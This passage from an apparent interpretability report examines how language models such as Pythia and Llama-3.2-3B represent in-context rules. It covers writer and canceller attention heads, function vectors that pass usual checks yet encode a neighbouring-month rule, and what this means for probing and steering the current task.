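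Wang first selected heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the demonstrations' labels, then tested each head on pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Heads that moved the output towards the right answer by at least 5% of the difference between the two prompts were "writers", and heads that moved it away by at least that much were "cancellers". Across the six combinations of model and rule family, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers.

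The next step was to set the outputs of each group to zero on 500 new prompts. The table shows the change in the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, for three of the six combinations.

| Model and rules | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, comparison | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1B, comparison | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
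| Pythia-1B, divisibility | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |

Removing only the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But removing both groups from the smallest model would lead a researcher to conclude that these heads don't matter for the comparison rules.

However, the models were only 55 to 61% accurate on these tasks before any change. If Wang drew the numbers and rules evenly, and A always marked the pairs that met the rule, a model that always answered B would score about 61% on the comparison rules and 71% on the divisibility rules. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models choosing the more common letter more often. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since Wang chose the heads using pairs of prompts in which only the rule changed.

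The results also depend on what replaces a head's output. In Pythia-1B, setting the writers' outputs to zero lowered accuracy on divisibility from 54.6% to 31.2%, but replacing them with averages raised it to 63.4%. In the smallest model, the exact cancellation in the table disappeared when averages replaced the outputs, and removing both groups then lowered the score by 0.17.

A head's role can change with the task. Removing the cancellers for the comparison rules from Pythia-410M made it worse at antonyms, so those heads supported the right answer on that task. Researchers should therefore measure supporting and suppressing heads separately on each task. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, ignoring its direction, isn't enough. On the comparison rules, Wang's top 20 by this measure included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers.

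### Vectors that perform the wrong task

A vector can pass the usual tests and still encode a different rule from the one in the demonstrations. A 2026 forum post calls such vectors "imposters". Its experiments used Llama-3.2-3B on the task of moving a month forward by a fixed number of places, so a shift of three turns "February" into "May". The researchers used Todd and colleagues' method to build a function vector for each shift from 0 to 11, then repeated this with demonstrations that used only some of the months.

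The vectors from the narrower demonstrations passed three checks. The model could do the task from the demonstrations, vectors from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99), and adding a vector to a prompt that contained only a query improved accuracy. Even the worst set of vectors raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%.

Whatever the shift, these vectors mostly made the model output a month next to the one in the query, such as January or March for February. The average score did not show this because a neighbouring month is the right answer for shifts of 1 and 11. A set of vectors that worked only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would score 3 out of 12, or 25%.

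To expose the problem, the researchers left out those three shifts and subtracted the share of answers that gave a neighbouring month from the share that were correct. The resulting score is +1 if the vector always performs the intended shift and −1 if it always gives a neighbouring month.

| Months in the demonstrations | Accuracy with demonstrations, hardest shift | Score of the vectors |
|---|---|---|
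| All 12 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 54% | −0.94 |

The failure of the narrow vectors showed up in a score that compared the intended rule with a specific rival, on inputs where the two give different answers. None of 672 combinations of layer and strength made these vectors work. The check on the model's own accuracy wrongly favoured them, because the model was more accurate with fewer months. Comparing them with random vectors would not have exposed the failure, because they had a real and consistent effect.

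The mismatch is also relevant to where the model represents the rule. When the demonstrations were narrow, the model could still apply the shift to months they didn't include, but the vector did not work for those months. Either the method missed part of the vector that the model uses, or the model gets part of the rule in another way. The experiment can't show which is true, because it covers only one model and one kind of task, and Hendel and colleagues' method produced no working vectors for the middle shifts.

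### Reading and steering the current task

The outcomes matter to anyone who wants to use a single vector to identify or change the task a model is performing. If the one-vector account is right, a probe trained on the middle-layer state at the final position would have access to everything the model took from the demonstrations, and overwriting that state would replace the task.

If the rule stays spread over the examples, a probe at one position might still identify the task, but changing that position would hardly affect the answer. Steering the model would require coordinated changes at many positions, as Cheng and Zhang recommend. Researchers probing one position could also mistake one demonstration's share of the rule for the whole rule.

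On the pooled account, replacing one vector is enough to change which task the model performs, but only between the layer where pooling finishes and the layer where the answer forms. Before that, the state at the final position is incomplete, and afterwards a new vector comes too late to affect the answer. In a long answer, the model may pool again before each word, so the experimenter would have to repeat the intervention each time. Deleting the vector might also fail to stop the model from performing the task if later heads can attend to the demonstrations again.

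The complexity and format tests would show how far we can trust any such vector. If single vectors fail on complex rules that the model follows, a decoder that reads the task from the vector may identify only a familiar part of the rule. If the vector changes with the format, a decoder trained on open questions may not recognise the same task in a multiple-choice prompt. The concept vectors described earlier would then be better for identifying the task, and function vectors built from prompts in the same format would be better for changing which task the model performs.
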